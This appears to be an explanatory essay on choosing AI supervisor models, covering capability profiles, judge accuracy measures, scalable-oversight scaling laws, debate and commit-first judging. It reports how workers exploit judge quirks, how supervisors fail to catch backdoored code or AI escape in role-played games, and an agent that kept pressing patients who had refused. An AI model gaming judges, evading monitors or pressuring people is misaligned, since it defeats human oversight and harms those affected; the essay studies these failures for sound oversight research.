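# Choosing which AI model should supervise which when their strengths differ by domain

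## Capability profiles and what it means for one model to supervise another

Developers and researchers now routinely use one AI model, the supervisor, to check the work of another, the worker. A large language model acting as supervisor can grade or correct the worker's answers, choose which of its drafts to keep, write the labels it trains on, or monitor it while it operates software. Developers and researchers use models for this mostly because models produce more than people can read, and much of it is too specialised for most readers to assess. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which examines what happens when supervisor and worker resemble each other, uses the term "AI oversight" for both evaluation and supervision by models.

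A model's capability profile is its performance in each domain, as opposed to one overall score. Profiles matter when choosing which model should supervise which, because the candidates' strengths are usually uneven. Suppose model A scores 90 out of 100 on a mathematics test and 50 on a law test, while model B scores 50 and 90. Both average 70, so ranking them by average produces a tie. But judging by their profiles, A should check B's mathematics and B should check A's law.

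Even in this toy case, the profiles don't fully settle which model should supervise which. B is a poor candidate to check A's mathematics, and the only alternative is A itself. A task like calculating damages in a contract dispute draws on both subjects, and nobody could predict from the separate scores how either model would do on it.

### How far real profiles differ

*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents (models that carry out tasks through a series of actions) on American healthcare administration. Each agent worked in a simulation of 20 healthcare apps and could consult a handbook of 1,290 documents. The tasks came from three domains. In prior authorization, the agent acts for a hospital and assembles the case an insurer requires before paying for a treatment. In utilization management, the agent acts for the insurer and rules on such requests. In care management,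 the agent contacts a patient, assesses their needs and writes a care plan. Each domain had 25 tasks, and each agent attempted every task three times. The figures below are the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Prior authorization | Utilization management | Care management | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.7 | 41.3 | 24.0 | 28.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24.0 | 17.3 | 32.0 | 24.4 |
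| GPT-5.5 | 29.3 | 32.0 | 1.3 | 20.9 |

Each model leads one domain, but some of the leads are thin. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in prior authorization by 22 successes to 18 out of 75, a difference that could easily be luck, and the margins of error on the overall scores are around eight points either way. The gap in care management is much larger. GPT-5.5 succeeded once in 75 attempts, while Opus 4.7 succeeded 24 times and solved 16 of the 25 tasks at least once. Chen and colleagues attribute the difficulty in that domain to conducting the conversation with the patient, since changes to the policy handbook barely changed GPT-5.5's score there.

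A capability profile reflects both the model and the agent software it runs in. Each company's models ran in that company's own software. When Opus 4.7 ran in a different program, OpenClaw, its care-management score fell from 32% to 20% and its overall score from 24.4% to 17.3%.

A model's capability profile may also change with its instructions. Johnson and Naimi (2026), in *When Agent Governance Helps*, ran the same benchmark with newer models added and a standard operating procedure placed before every task. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 40% of the prior-authorization tasks and 16% of the utilization-management tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 20% and 36%. Each model was stronger in one domain, much like models A and B, but these figures come from single attempts at 25 tasks, so the reversal depends on a handful of cases. When Johnson and Naimi replaced the standard procedure with instructions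 written for each case, Opus 4.8 rose to 68% and 39%, above Sonnet's earlier figures in both domains. Sonnet was not tested with case-specific instructions in both domains, so these results don't allow a fair comparison between the two models.

These figures all measure how well models do the work, but models have a separate capability profile for judging it. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, gave 16 small models a question, the correct answer and another model's solution, and asked whether the solution was right. When limited to a one-word verdict, Qwen2.5-7B judged correctly 95.9% of the time in mathematics but only 58.7% of the time in general reasoning, which includes common sense and working out whom a pronoun refers to. When it could reason first, its average over all the tests rose from 77% to 87%. Other small models, including Phi-4, showed a gap of only about ten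 points between the two domains. Testing Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics alone would have badly overstated its ability as a general judge.

### The three jobs of a supervisor

"Supervision" covers jobs that differ in what the supervisor sees and in what a mistake costs.

In the most familiar form of supervision, the supervisor reads a finished answer and gives it a score or verdict. Researchers use these judgments to compare systems, and developers use them to filter outputs, for instance by having the worker try again until the supervisor accepts an answer. A wrong judgment does limited damage here because the answer is saved and someone can judge it again.

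A supervisor that produces training labels or rewards has a more lasting effect, because its verdicts determine what the worker learns. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *Competence, Not Accuracy* that developers already use model judges this way in reinforcement learning (training by reward) where no program can check the answers. They also warn that using a judge in training creates selection pressure. The worker gets better at whatever the judge rewards, including exploiting any quirk that makes the judge accept a bad answer, and it keeps the habit after the judge is removed.

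The remaining job is to watch an agent as it acts. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes language models that review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, so that an action can be blocked before it causes harm. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), effective monitoring detects ordinary mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. The monitoring system in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) has several layers, including a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent, and ends with a human response.

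The healthcare benchmark illustrates how watching an agent work differs from judging the result. In 337 of the 5,886 failed attempts, the agent kept rewording and widening its offer of a care programme until a patient who had refused said yes. A supervisor that read only the finished record would see only that the patient had consented, while one that followed the conversation could have stopped the agent after the first refusal.

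### Two default rules

One common rule for choosing a supervisor is to use the strongest available model. Laddha and colleagues describe this practice in judging, where well-known evaluation systems use proprietary models such as GPT-4 to score other models' answers. Monitoring practice is similar. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical setup in which one frontier agent, meaning one at the leading edge of capability, monitors another.

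The other rule is that a weaker but more trusted model supervises a stronger one, because a strong model might have aims its developers do not know about, while an older or more limited model is less likely to be able to hide any. Trust and skill are separate grounds for choosing a supervisor, and monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) list a monitor's capability and its trustworthiness as separate claims for evaluators to test in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*.

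Both rules assume a single order of strength among the models, but when profiles are uneven, the order changes by domain. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks highest of the three models in the overall column of the healthcare table, so it would be chosen to check GPT-5.5's prior-authorization work, even though it had 14 successes on that work and GPT-5.5 had 22. The second rule can't be applied to models A and B at all, because A is weaker in law and stronger in mathematics. An overall ranking may still help predict which model will supervise well, but it isn't enough to decide the choice on its own.

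### Measuring a supervisor

Doing better than the default rules requires measuring how well a particular supervisor judges a particular worker's answers. Suppose a worker answers 100 questions, 60 of them correctly, and a supervisor accepts or rejects each answer.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 58 | 42 | 100 |

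The true acceptance rate is the share of correct answers that the supervisor accepts, here 48 out of 60, or 80%. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, here 10 out of 40, or 25%. (Many papers call these the true and false positive rates.) Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, here 48 out of 58, or about 83%. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) points out that precision is also the accuracy a worker approaches if it keeps trying until the supervisor accepts. The paper defines the verifier gain as this accuracy minus the worker's unaided accuracy, here 83% minus 60%, or about 23 percentage points.

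Precision depends heavily on the worker, so a supervisor's precision with one worker is a poor guide to its precision with another. If the same supervisor, with the same two acceptance rates, checks a worker that gets only 20 answers in 100 right, it accepts 16 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, and its precision drops to 44%.

Many supervisors give a score instead of a yes or no, and for these researchers often use the AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The measure works on plain verdicts too, if an acceptance counts as 1 and a rejection as 0. The table contains 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. In 48 × 30 = 1,440 of them the supervisor accepted the correct answer and rejected the wrong one.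 In 840 it gave both the same verdict, and half of those count. That makes 1,860 out of 2,400, or 0.775. For yes-or-no verdicts there is a shortcut:

AUC = ½ × (1 + true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate)

Unlike precision, the AUC does not change merely because the worker gets more or fewer answers right. This makes it useful for comparing supervisors, but it can overstate how well a supervisor will perform in use.

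In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 4,530 answers to questions about solar-cell research, of which only 20.4% were correct. When given the correct answer, Opus 5.5 accepted 0.1% of the wrong answers and rejected 2.3% of the correct ones. In reference-free judging, where the supervisor isn't given the correct answer, it accepted 11.1% of the wrong answers and rejected 30.7% of the correct ones. Those reference-free rates give an AUC of 0.79, slightly better than the invented supervisor's. But because most of the answers were wrong, nearly four in ten of those it accepted were wrong too.

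Looking only at the total a judge reports doesn't help either. When Han and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the passages that the workers had retrieved, but still no answer key, it estimated the workers' accuracy at 20.8%, which was almost exactly right. However, it rejected a third of the correct answers and accepted 8.9% of the wrong ones, and the two kinds of mistake cancelled out in the total. These questions are unusually hard to judge because many ask for something like a median over a large body of papers, which no judge could confirm from a few passages.

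### Competence, favouritism and shared errors

The invented supervisor could have accepted the ten wrong answers for different reasons. One is a lack of competence, since it may not know the subject well enough to tell that they are wrong. Capability profiles bear most directly on the choice of supervisor in this case. Chen, Wei and colleagues argue that a judge without a reference answer has to work out the answer itself, unless it has an easier check, such as a rubric or the units of a physical quantity.

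The supervisor may instead be competent but show favouritism, giving its own outputs, or those of its relatives, more credit than their quality deserves. Relatives are models in the same family, which means they come from one developer and share a base model (the model before its later rounds of training), training data or a training method. Lu and colleagues, however, count base models and the models developers make from them as separate families, so some of the pairs they report as cross-family are relatives under the definition above.

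The healthcare study shows how hard it is to tell from scores alone whether a judge favours its own model family. A Claude model judged part of each attempt. When GLM-5.2, from a different developer, judged three of the systems again, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 28.0% to 21.8% while GPT-5.5 stayed at 20.9%, which nearly eliminated Claude's lead. The Claude judge may have favoured Opus 4.6, but GLM-5.2 may just be stricter, since it also lowered the score of its own relative, GLM-5.1, from 18.7% to 16.4%. A healthcare worker who reviewed nine of the Opus 4.6 attempts also agreed with the Claude judge on 66 of 69 decisions. I would not call this favouritism on the current evidence, but ruling it out would take a test designed for that purpose.

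Even an impartial supervisor can miss errors that it shares with the worker. If both have learned the same wrong filing deadline, for example, the supervisor will accept the mistake. *Great Models Think Alike* found that judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, and that mistakes grew more alike as capability rose across the models it studied. If that trend continues, replacing a supervisor with a more capable one could improve its competence but also cause it to share more of the worker's errors.

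## What an overall capability ranking predicts about supervision

Models that rank higher overall tend to be better judges. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) ranked 15 models twice, once by the quality of their answers to user requests and once by how well they picked the better of two given answers. GPT-4o supplied the reference verdicts for both rankings. The two rankings correlated at 0.97 on a set of mostly technical requests and at 0.84 on a more open-ended set, where 1 would mean the same order.

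Those figures leave out the hard cases. The researchers discarded every pair of answers for which GPT-4o changed its verdict when the order was swapped, which was more than half of the pairs. When those pairs were included, the correlations fell to 0.79 and 0.74. So a ranking predicts judging ability best when one answer is clearly better, and the choice of judge probably matters least in those cases.

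A higher-ranked model can also be the worse judge. Liu and colleagues later compared 23 models' scores as judges with their ranks on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked 38th and Qwen2.5-72B 51st, but Qwen scored 79.2 as a judge and Haiku 62.0. Qwen still led by 72.7 to 62.0 when a Claude model supplied the reference verdicts. *UQ* (2025) found a similar reversal on 500 very hard exam questions, where o3 answered fewer correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro but was better at telling whether an answer was right.

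These comparisons rank supervisors against one another. They don't show how far ahead of its supervisor a worker can be before supervision fails.

### From a capability gap to a chance of success

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) treats supervision as a game with one winner. The worker tries to get something past the supervisor, and the supervisor tries to stop it.

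They began by playing every supervisor against every worker and recording how often each side won. From these results they gave each model two Elo scores for the game, one as supervisor and one as worker. Elo is the rating system used in chess, and only the difference between two scores matters. If S is the supervisor's score and W is the worker's, then

P(supervisor wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((W − S)/400))

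A supervisor has a 50% chance of success when its score equals that of the model it supervises. The chance falls to 36% if the supervisor trails by 100 points, 24% if it trails by 200, and 9% if it trails by 400.

The next step links these game scores to general capability, g, for which Engels and colleagues used Chatbot Arena ratings. They model a game score as a line with a flat stretch at each end:

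- E₁, if g is at or below g₁
- E₁ + α(g − g₁), if g is between g₁ and g₂
- E₂, if g is at or above g₂

Below g₁ a model can't play the game at all, so small improvements in general capability make no difference. Above g₂ further improvement doesn't help, as with two perfect players of noughts and crosses. Between g₁ and g₂, each point of general capability adds α points in the game. Engels and colleagues tested this pattern on a simple counting game with a known winning strategy. The weakest models were about equally bad, the middle ones improved steadily, and the strongest found the strategy and levelled off, although some of the weaker models didn't fit the curve.

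In each game, supervisors and workers have separate lines relating general rating to game score, so the same gap in general rating can give the supervisor very different chances of winning. Suppose the supervisor has a general rating of 1200 and the worker 1400. In one game, both roles' scores equal their general ratings, so the supervisor trails by 200 points and wins 24% of the time. In another, the supervisor still scores 1200, but every worker scores 1100 regardless of general rating, so the supervisor leads by 100 points and wins 64% of the time.

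When the capability gap is large, it may help to cross it in stages, with a trusted model supervising a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a still stronger one. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose the supervisor's and worker's game scores both rise one point for each point of general capability, and a supervisor is 400 game points ahead of an equally capable worker. Against a worker 400 general points stronger, the supervisor has no lead and wins half the time. With an intermediate model halfway between them, each stage succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With three equal stages, the overall chance falls to 56%.

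Engels and colleagues applied this to four games, choosing the best number of stages for each. The last column below shows the chance of success when the final worker is 400 general points above the first supervisor.

| Game | What the supervisor has to do | Supervisor's score as general capability rises | Worker's score as general capability rises | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
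| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Rises | About flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the player with a hidden hostile role | Rises faster than the worker's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice hidden tampering in a program | Rises slowly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | Rises | About flat | 9.4% |

With the same gap, the supervisor's chance of success ranges from about one in eleven to about one in two, depending on the game. Debate's lead is less impressive than it looks, because a judge that picks a side at random is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. Wargames shares Debate's favourable pattern, in which supervisors improve and workers do not, but it has the lowest success rate because a rising score helps a supervisor little when it starts far behind.

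In Backdoor Code, more capable workers did better mainly because more of their tampered programs worked. Among the programs that worked, stronger workers' tampering was no more likely to escape notice than weaker workers'.

I would not rely on the percentages. The 14 models in the study spanned only 274 Arena points, from 1103 to 1377, so a 400-point gap is larger than any the researchers observed. The projection also assumes that the lines keep rising without leveling off, and the workers were ordinary models that the researchers had told to play the adversary. The finding that the slopes and starting points differ from game to game is much better supported, because it comes directly from the matches.

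### Weaker judges of stronger models

An earlier study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), tested whether arguments from a stronger model help a weaker one judge correctly, and found that the type of task matters. Gemini Pro 1.5 supplied the arguments. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself, all long superseded.

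Every question had two possible answers, and the study compared three main protocols. In direct question answering, the judge chose an answer without help. In consultancy, one model, the consultant, argued for an answer and the judge could question it. The researchers ran each consultancy question twice, once with the consultant arguing for the right answer and once for the wrong one. In debate, two models argued for opposite answers over three rounds.

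The nine tasks fell into three types. In extractive tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see. In closed tasks, which included mathematics, science and logic, the debaters and the judge had the same information. The multimodal task added images that the debaters and the judge could all see.

Judging ability roughly followed general capability. Gemma 7B was the worst judge, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 were about level, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was the best. Debate also beat consultancy on every type of task, but consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

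Compared with direct answering, the benefit of debate depended on the task:

- **Extractive tasks:** debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B. Letting the judge read the article helped more.
- **Closed tasks:** GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate, and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference. Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse.
- **Multimodal task:** there was no clear difference for Gemini Pro 1.5, the only judge that could read images.

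Debate therefore helped most when the stronger model had information that the judge lacked. Gemma 7B didn't benefit even then, which looks like the lower flat stretch in Engels and colleagues' model. Kenton and colleagues likewise suspect that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the arguments.

The paper also covers cases where the stronger model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. In consultancy, judges tended to accept that answer whether it was right or wrong. Adding an opposing debater made them much better at rejecting wrong answers, but somewhat worse at accepting right ones.

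More recent work suggests that the size of the capability gap doesn't predict when a critic will help a weaker judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a stronger model propose and defend an answer, then added a critic that could agree or disagree. The critic made the weaker judge more accurate in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two.

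Two of the pairings had almost the same gap in solo accuracy on programming problems. Qwen3.5-122B solved 73.7% of the problems by itself, and its judge, Qwen3.5-35B, solved 65.2%. gpt-oss-120B solved 67.7%, and its judge, gpt-oss-20B, solved 59.0%. The critic raised the Qwen judge's score by 7 to 14 points, depending on the prompt, but had no measurable effect on the gpt-oss judge's score.

Elasky and colleagues found that pairings gained only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the criticism. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had done its own checking 67–82% of the time. With a critic, this fell to 16–31%. The study had only five pairings, and the three that gained were also the most capable, so general capability may still be part of the explanation.

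*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that a smaller capability gap is enough. Its debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and its judges included non-expert people, small open models and proprietary models. Although the proprietary models were closest to the debaters in capability and the people were among the furthest away, it was the people who corrected their judgments.

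### A second model's surprise at an answer

A supervisor can help detect errors without arguing or giving a verdict. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had a second model read a question and the worker's answer, and measured how improbable the answer was under the second model. In their example, Llama-3-8B answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Qwen2.5-7B assigns "1942" a low probability, which flags the answer as a likely mistake.

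Their main measure is cross-model perplexity:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

In this formula, x is the question, and y₁ to y_T are the T tokens (words or pieces of words) of the worker's answer. The second model gives each token a probability p, based on the question and the tokens before it, and the sum runs over all T tokens. A one-token answer has a perplexity of 2 if its probability is 0.5, and 100 if its probability is 0.01.

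Gorbett and Jana then tested whether perplexity detects errors better when the second model is more capable than the worker by a wider margin. They measured detection by AUC, which here is the chance that a wrong answer has higher perplexity than a correct one. They calculated the capability gap as the difference between the two models' accuracy on the same test, which reflects relevant skill more closely than an overall ranking does.

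| Test | Type of question | Correlation between AUC and capability gap |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple choice in 57 subjects | +0.12 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia with short free-form answers | +0.63 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics, worked step by step | −0.22 |

Only the TriviaQA correlation is clearly distinguishable from chance. Gorbett and Jana's explanation is that open-ended recall requires the second model to know things the worker doesn't, and a model of the same size may have the same gaps. The +0.63 comes from a version of the test that supplies a supporting passage. Without the passage, the correlation is similar, about +0.61.

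On MMLU, same-sized models from different families checked other models as well as much stronger models did. The best result, an AUC of 0.90, came from Qwen-7B checking OLMo-7B, with a capability gap of 15 percentage points. When Qwen-7B checked Gemma-270M, the gap was 47 points but the AUC was only 0.83. Gorbett and Jana conclude that differences in training matter more here than a lead in capability.

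That conclusion may go too far, because models of the same size weren't always equally good. Qwen-7B scored 72% on MMLU and OLMo-7B 56%. In the two pairs whose accuracy was almost identical, the AUC was only 0.58, and the reported correlation excludes those pairs. Including them raises the correlation to about +0.32, which could still be due to chance with 15 pairs. The MMLU results are good evidence that a modest lead can be as useful as a large one, but much weaker evidence that a supervisor needs no lead at all.

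On GSM8K, perplexity was a poor signal whatever the gap, with an average AUC of 0.62. Having the second model solve the problem itself and comparing the final answers gave an AUC of 0.90 but took more computation. So the lack of a correlation on GSM8K may be due more to the method than to mathematical skill being irrelevant.

All of these were small open models, with 270 million to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), and the supervisor was always at least as accurate as the worker. The results may therefore not hold for frontier models, or for a weak supervisor checking a stronger worker.

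### Using a ranking as a first filter

A ranking is most useful for ruling out models that are too weak to supervise a given worker. It is much less useful for choosing among the leaders, because their order is often uncertain. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examined 14 benchmarks and found that on 12 of them, the scores could not reliably separate several leading models. On one test of instruction following, this group included 19 of 81 models. The model ranked first may therefore owe its position to luck.

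Even a real lead in overall capability may not improve supervision. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems and check one another's solutions. On problems of medium difficulty, checking ability rose steadily with solving ability. On easy problems solving ability made little difference, and on hard ones it helped only past a threshold. Errors by stronger workers were also harder to detect. When the workers were strong, or the problems very easy or very hard, replacing GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as the checker sometimes barely worsened the results, because neither checker improved them much.

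A sensible shortlist would therefore include the whole leading tier, not just the top-ranked model. For knowledge questions, it could also include a somewhat lower-ranked model from another family. Choosing among them still requires testing each one on the worker's answers.

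## Testing whether a supervisor can do the task it will judge

Chen and colleagues argue in *Competence, Not Accuracy* that a supervisor without the correct answer has to work it out itself. If so, it can judge answers in a subject only about as well as it can solve problems in that subject. Developers can then get an idea of how well it will judge by first giving it some of those problems to solve.

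### A judge that solves the problem and compares answers

In the model that Chen and colleagues build on this idea, each question has k possible answers, only one of them right. The supervisor answers the question independently of the worker and is right with probability c, its competence. When it is wrong, it is equally likely to give any of the k − 1 wrong answers. It accepts the worker's answer if the two answers match.

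If the worker is right, the supervisor accepts whenever it is right too, so its true acceptance rate is c. If the worker is wrong, the supervisor accepts only if it has made the same mistake. It is wrong with probability 1 − c, and one in k − 1 of its wrong answers will match the worker's, so its false acceptance rate is (1 − c)/(k − 1). The shortcut for the AUC of yes-or-no verdicts then gives:

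AUC = ½ × (1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1)) = ½ + (ck − 1)/(2(k − 1))

With four possible answers, this works out as follows:

| Competence (c) | True acceptance rate | False acceptance rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25% | 25% | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 40% | 20% | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 70% | 10% | 0.80 |

A supervisor with a competence of 0.25 on four-option questions is guessing, so its verdicts separate correct answers from incorrect ones no better than chance. In general, the AUC rises above 0.5 only if the competence c is greater than 1/k, where k is the number of options.

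When answers are free text, two solvers seldom make the same mistake, so k is effectively infinite and the AUC becomes (1 + c)/2. A competence of 0.40 then gives an AUC of 0.70 instead of 0.60. The supervisor still rejects 60% of the correct answers, but it almost never accepts a wrong one.

In this model, a supervisor needs a competence above 1/k to give useful judgments, but that isn't sufficient. With four options, a competence of 0.30 is above the threshold of 0.25 but gives an AUC of only 0.53. The formula also gives only an upper limit, because random variation in a supervisor's scores pulls the AUC towards 0.5, as does any tendency to make the same mistakes as the worker. MiMo-7B, one of the judges that Chen and colleagues tested, solved 42% of a set of four-option science questions. That should allow an AUC of up to 0.61, but the measured AUC was 0.47, no better than guessing.

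### How mixing easy and hard questions inflates the AUC

A supervisor can also get a high AUC just by telling easy questions from hard ones. Suppose a worker answers two questions ten times each, getting the easy one right nine times and the hard one right once. The supervisor scores every response to the easy question high and every response to the hard one low, without reading any of the answers.

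Pooling the answers gives 10 correct and 10 wrong ones, which form 100 correct-wrong pairs. In 81 pairs, the correct answer belongs to the easy question and the wrong one to the hard question, so the correct answer gets the higher score. In 18 pairs, both answers belong to the same question and tie. In the remaining pair, the wrong answer gets the higher score. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, even though the supervisor cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one on either question.

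Chen and colleagues fix this by comparing correct and wrong answers only within the same question. That leaves the 18 tied pairs, and the AUC falls to 0.5. The method needs several answers to each question, and it can't use questions that the worker always gets right or always gets wrong.

A pooled AUC can reflect how well the supervisor identifies hard questions. This is useful for picking out questions that a person should look at, but it doesn't help in choosing the best of several drafts of the same answer.

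### What the measurements show

Chen and colleagues tested the model while an optimiser repeatedly rewrote the instructions of a worker, Claude Haiku. Claude Sonnet scored the worker's answers, but its scores did not affect which rewrites the optimiser kept. To measure Sonnet's competence, they had it answer the questions itself.

| Task | Possible answers | Sonnet's competence | Highest AUC the model allows | Pooled AUC | AUC within questions |
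|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | 5 | 26.7% | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Factual questions | Free text | 56.7% | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Graduate science | 4 | 62.6% | 0.75 | 0.74 | Not available |

In mathematics, Sonnet did little better than guessing at solving the problems, and its verdicts carried no usable information. On the factual questions, the pooled AUC is above the ceiling, but the within-question AUC is below it, as the model predicts. The science test had only one answer per question, so its pooled AUC may be inflated.

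Claude Haiku, tested as a second judge, had an AUC of 0.79 in science, above the model's predicted ceiling of 0.69. Pooling may explain this too, or reading the worker's reasoning may have helped Haiku reach an answer it could not find alone.

Haiku also solved more of the factual questions than Sonnet, 63.3% against 56.7%, but was worse at judging answers to them, with a within-question AUC of 0.63. A plausible reason is that a Haiku model had written the answers, so the judge may have shared the writer's mistakes.

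Four judges from other developers showed a similar pattern. In mathematics, their competence was 8–21% and their AUCs were 0.31–0.57. On factual questions, their competence was 33–80% and their AUCs were 0.67–0.80, though these figures are pooled and so probably too high. DeepSeek-V4-flash, for example, solved 73% of the science questions and judged them with an AUC of 0.76, but solved only 8% of the mathematics and judged it with an AUC of 0.31.

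*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* examines the same link in a different kind of task. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers to technical requests. One error removed a condition from a database command, so the command deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. Qwen3-8B then revised each answer twice, once with feedback explaining the fix and once without. The researchers kept the cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the error, and asked Gemini 3 Flash which revision was better.

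Flash picked the fixed version 87.7% of the time on problems it could also fix unaided, and 72.2% of the time on problems it could fix only with feedback. When Qwen3-8B judged its own pairs of revisions, it was right in 67.6% of cases, while the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 80.8%. Some errors may be harder both to fix and to notice, so the study doesn't show that inability to do a task causes bad judging. But the correlation is enough for choosing a supervisor. Lu and colleagues also found that, across 21 models, accuracy at checking solutions rose with accuracy at producing them.

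The 72.2% also shows a limit of the solver model, because Flash often recognised a correction that it had failed to make itself.

### Why published scores overstate competence

Relying on published scores instead of testing each candidate would have been badly misleading for Sonnet on the science questions. Sonnet scored 84.0% when Chen and colleagues left out the questions on which it ran out of space before answering. Counting those as failures lowered its score to 62.6%. On a newer set of similar questions, which Sonnet was less likely to have seen in training, it scored 54.7%. The solver model gives an AUC of 0.89 for a score of 84.0% and 0.70 for a score of 54.7%.

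Most of that drop comes from the unanswered questions. Models tend to run out of space on problems they cannot solve, so excluding unanswered questions leaves mostly problems they can solve. The remaining eight points may reflect memorised answers, or the newer questions may be harder.

Correct answers can also overstate competence. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examined how leading models reached their correct answers to very hard science and mathematics problems. Depending on the model, 8.2–44.1% of the correct answers came from shortcuts such as guessing or numerical search. For example, one model that had to find six consecutive primes from their 32-digit product took the sixth root and tried the primes nearby.

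How a supervisor found the right answer matters less if it will only compare final answers, because any right answer is an equally good standard. It matters more if the supervisor has to check a derivation, because a model that guessed the answer has not shown that it can follow the steps.

### Making the supervisor commit to an answer first

Under the solver model, the supervisor reaches its answer independently, but supervisors usually see the worker's answer. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured the effect of this using a judge, Qwen3-4B, that could solve 93% of a set of school mathematics problems. If the judge solved each problem itself and compared answers, it should accept at most about 7% of the wrong ones.

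Qwen3-4B accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers when it could see the worker's answer, even though its instructions told it to solve the problem itself. It accepted 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before making any comparison, so it already had the competence to reject most of the wrong answers but mostly failed to use it in the first setup. The 71.9% rate is not typical, because the worker had trained on this judge's verdicts and its wrong answers were unusually persuasive.

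The method, now called commit-first judging, depends on the judge's answer being right. Zhou also had judges select one program from 16 for each of 120 coding problems. Qwen3-8B approved a share of its selected programs that was 38 percentage points higher than the share that worked, and committing first cut this excess to 23 points. For Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, committing first raised the excess from 59 points to 64.

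Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested the method with stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote solutions to four small Python tasks. Half of each solution's score came from tests that the search could use, and half came from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, running in a popular evaluation program with its recommended settings. Sonnet wrote eight solutions in each of twelve rounds, 96 in total, and the two highest-scoring solutions from each round became the starting point for the next. Gozel counted the judge as fooled when a solution scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed a separate set of hidden tests.

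Gozel ran the main conditions twice. On two of the tasks Sonnet wrote correct code from the start, so there was nothing to fool the judge with. The other two gave these results:

| Task | Judge | Ordinary judging: times fooled out of 96 | Commit-first judging: times fooled out of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | Opus 4.8 | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Merging overlapping intervals | Haiku 4.5 (one run) | 4 | 0 |
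| Reading durations from text | Opus 4.8 | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

In the interval task, the faulty programs merged intervals that do not touch, turning 1–2 and 3–4 into 1–4. Opus correctly described what the responsible line did, but cited it as a reason for a perfect score. Haiku 4.5, the smaller and cheaper judge, was hardly fooled.

Gozel then had both judges attempt each task three times. Haiku solved the interval task every time and Opus only once, and some of Opus's own solutions contained versions of the same mistake. Neither judge solved the duration task, where committing first made things worse. With ordinary judging, both runs had ended with correct code. When Opus committed first, its program accepted badly formed durations, and in one of the two runs the worker's solutions settled at the same hidden-test score as that program, 0.667, while the score guiding the search was 0.99.

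Gozel concludes that the solving test predicts where committing first is safe. The duration task supports this, but the interval task is less convincing because commit-first judging relied on a single attempt by Opus at a problem it solved only one time in three. The committed program was correct in the run for which Gozel recorded it, but a wrong program could have become the standard for all 96 solutions. A judge with a middling success rate should probably make several attempts and commit only if they agree.

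The experiment is also very small, with four tasks, two runs of the main conditions, and single runs with Haiku. It shows that a stronger model can be a much worse judge of a particular task, but not how often that happens. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, which is a commercial reason to find faults in them, although the run records are public.

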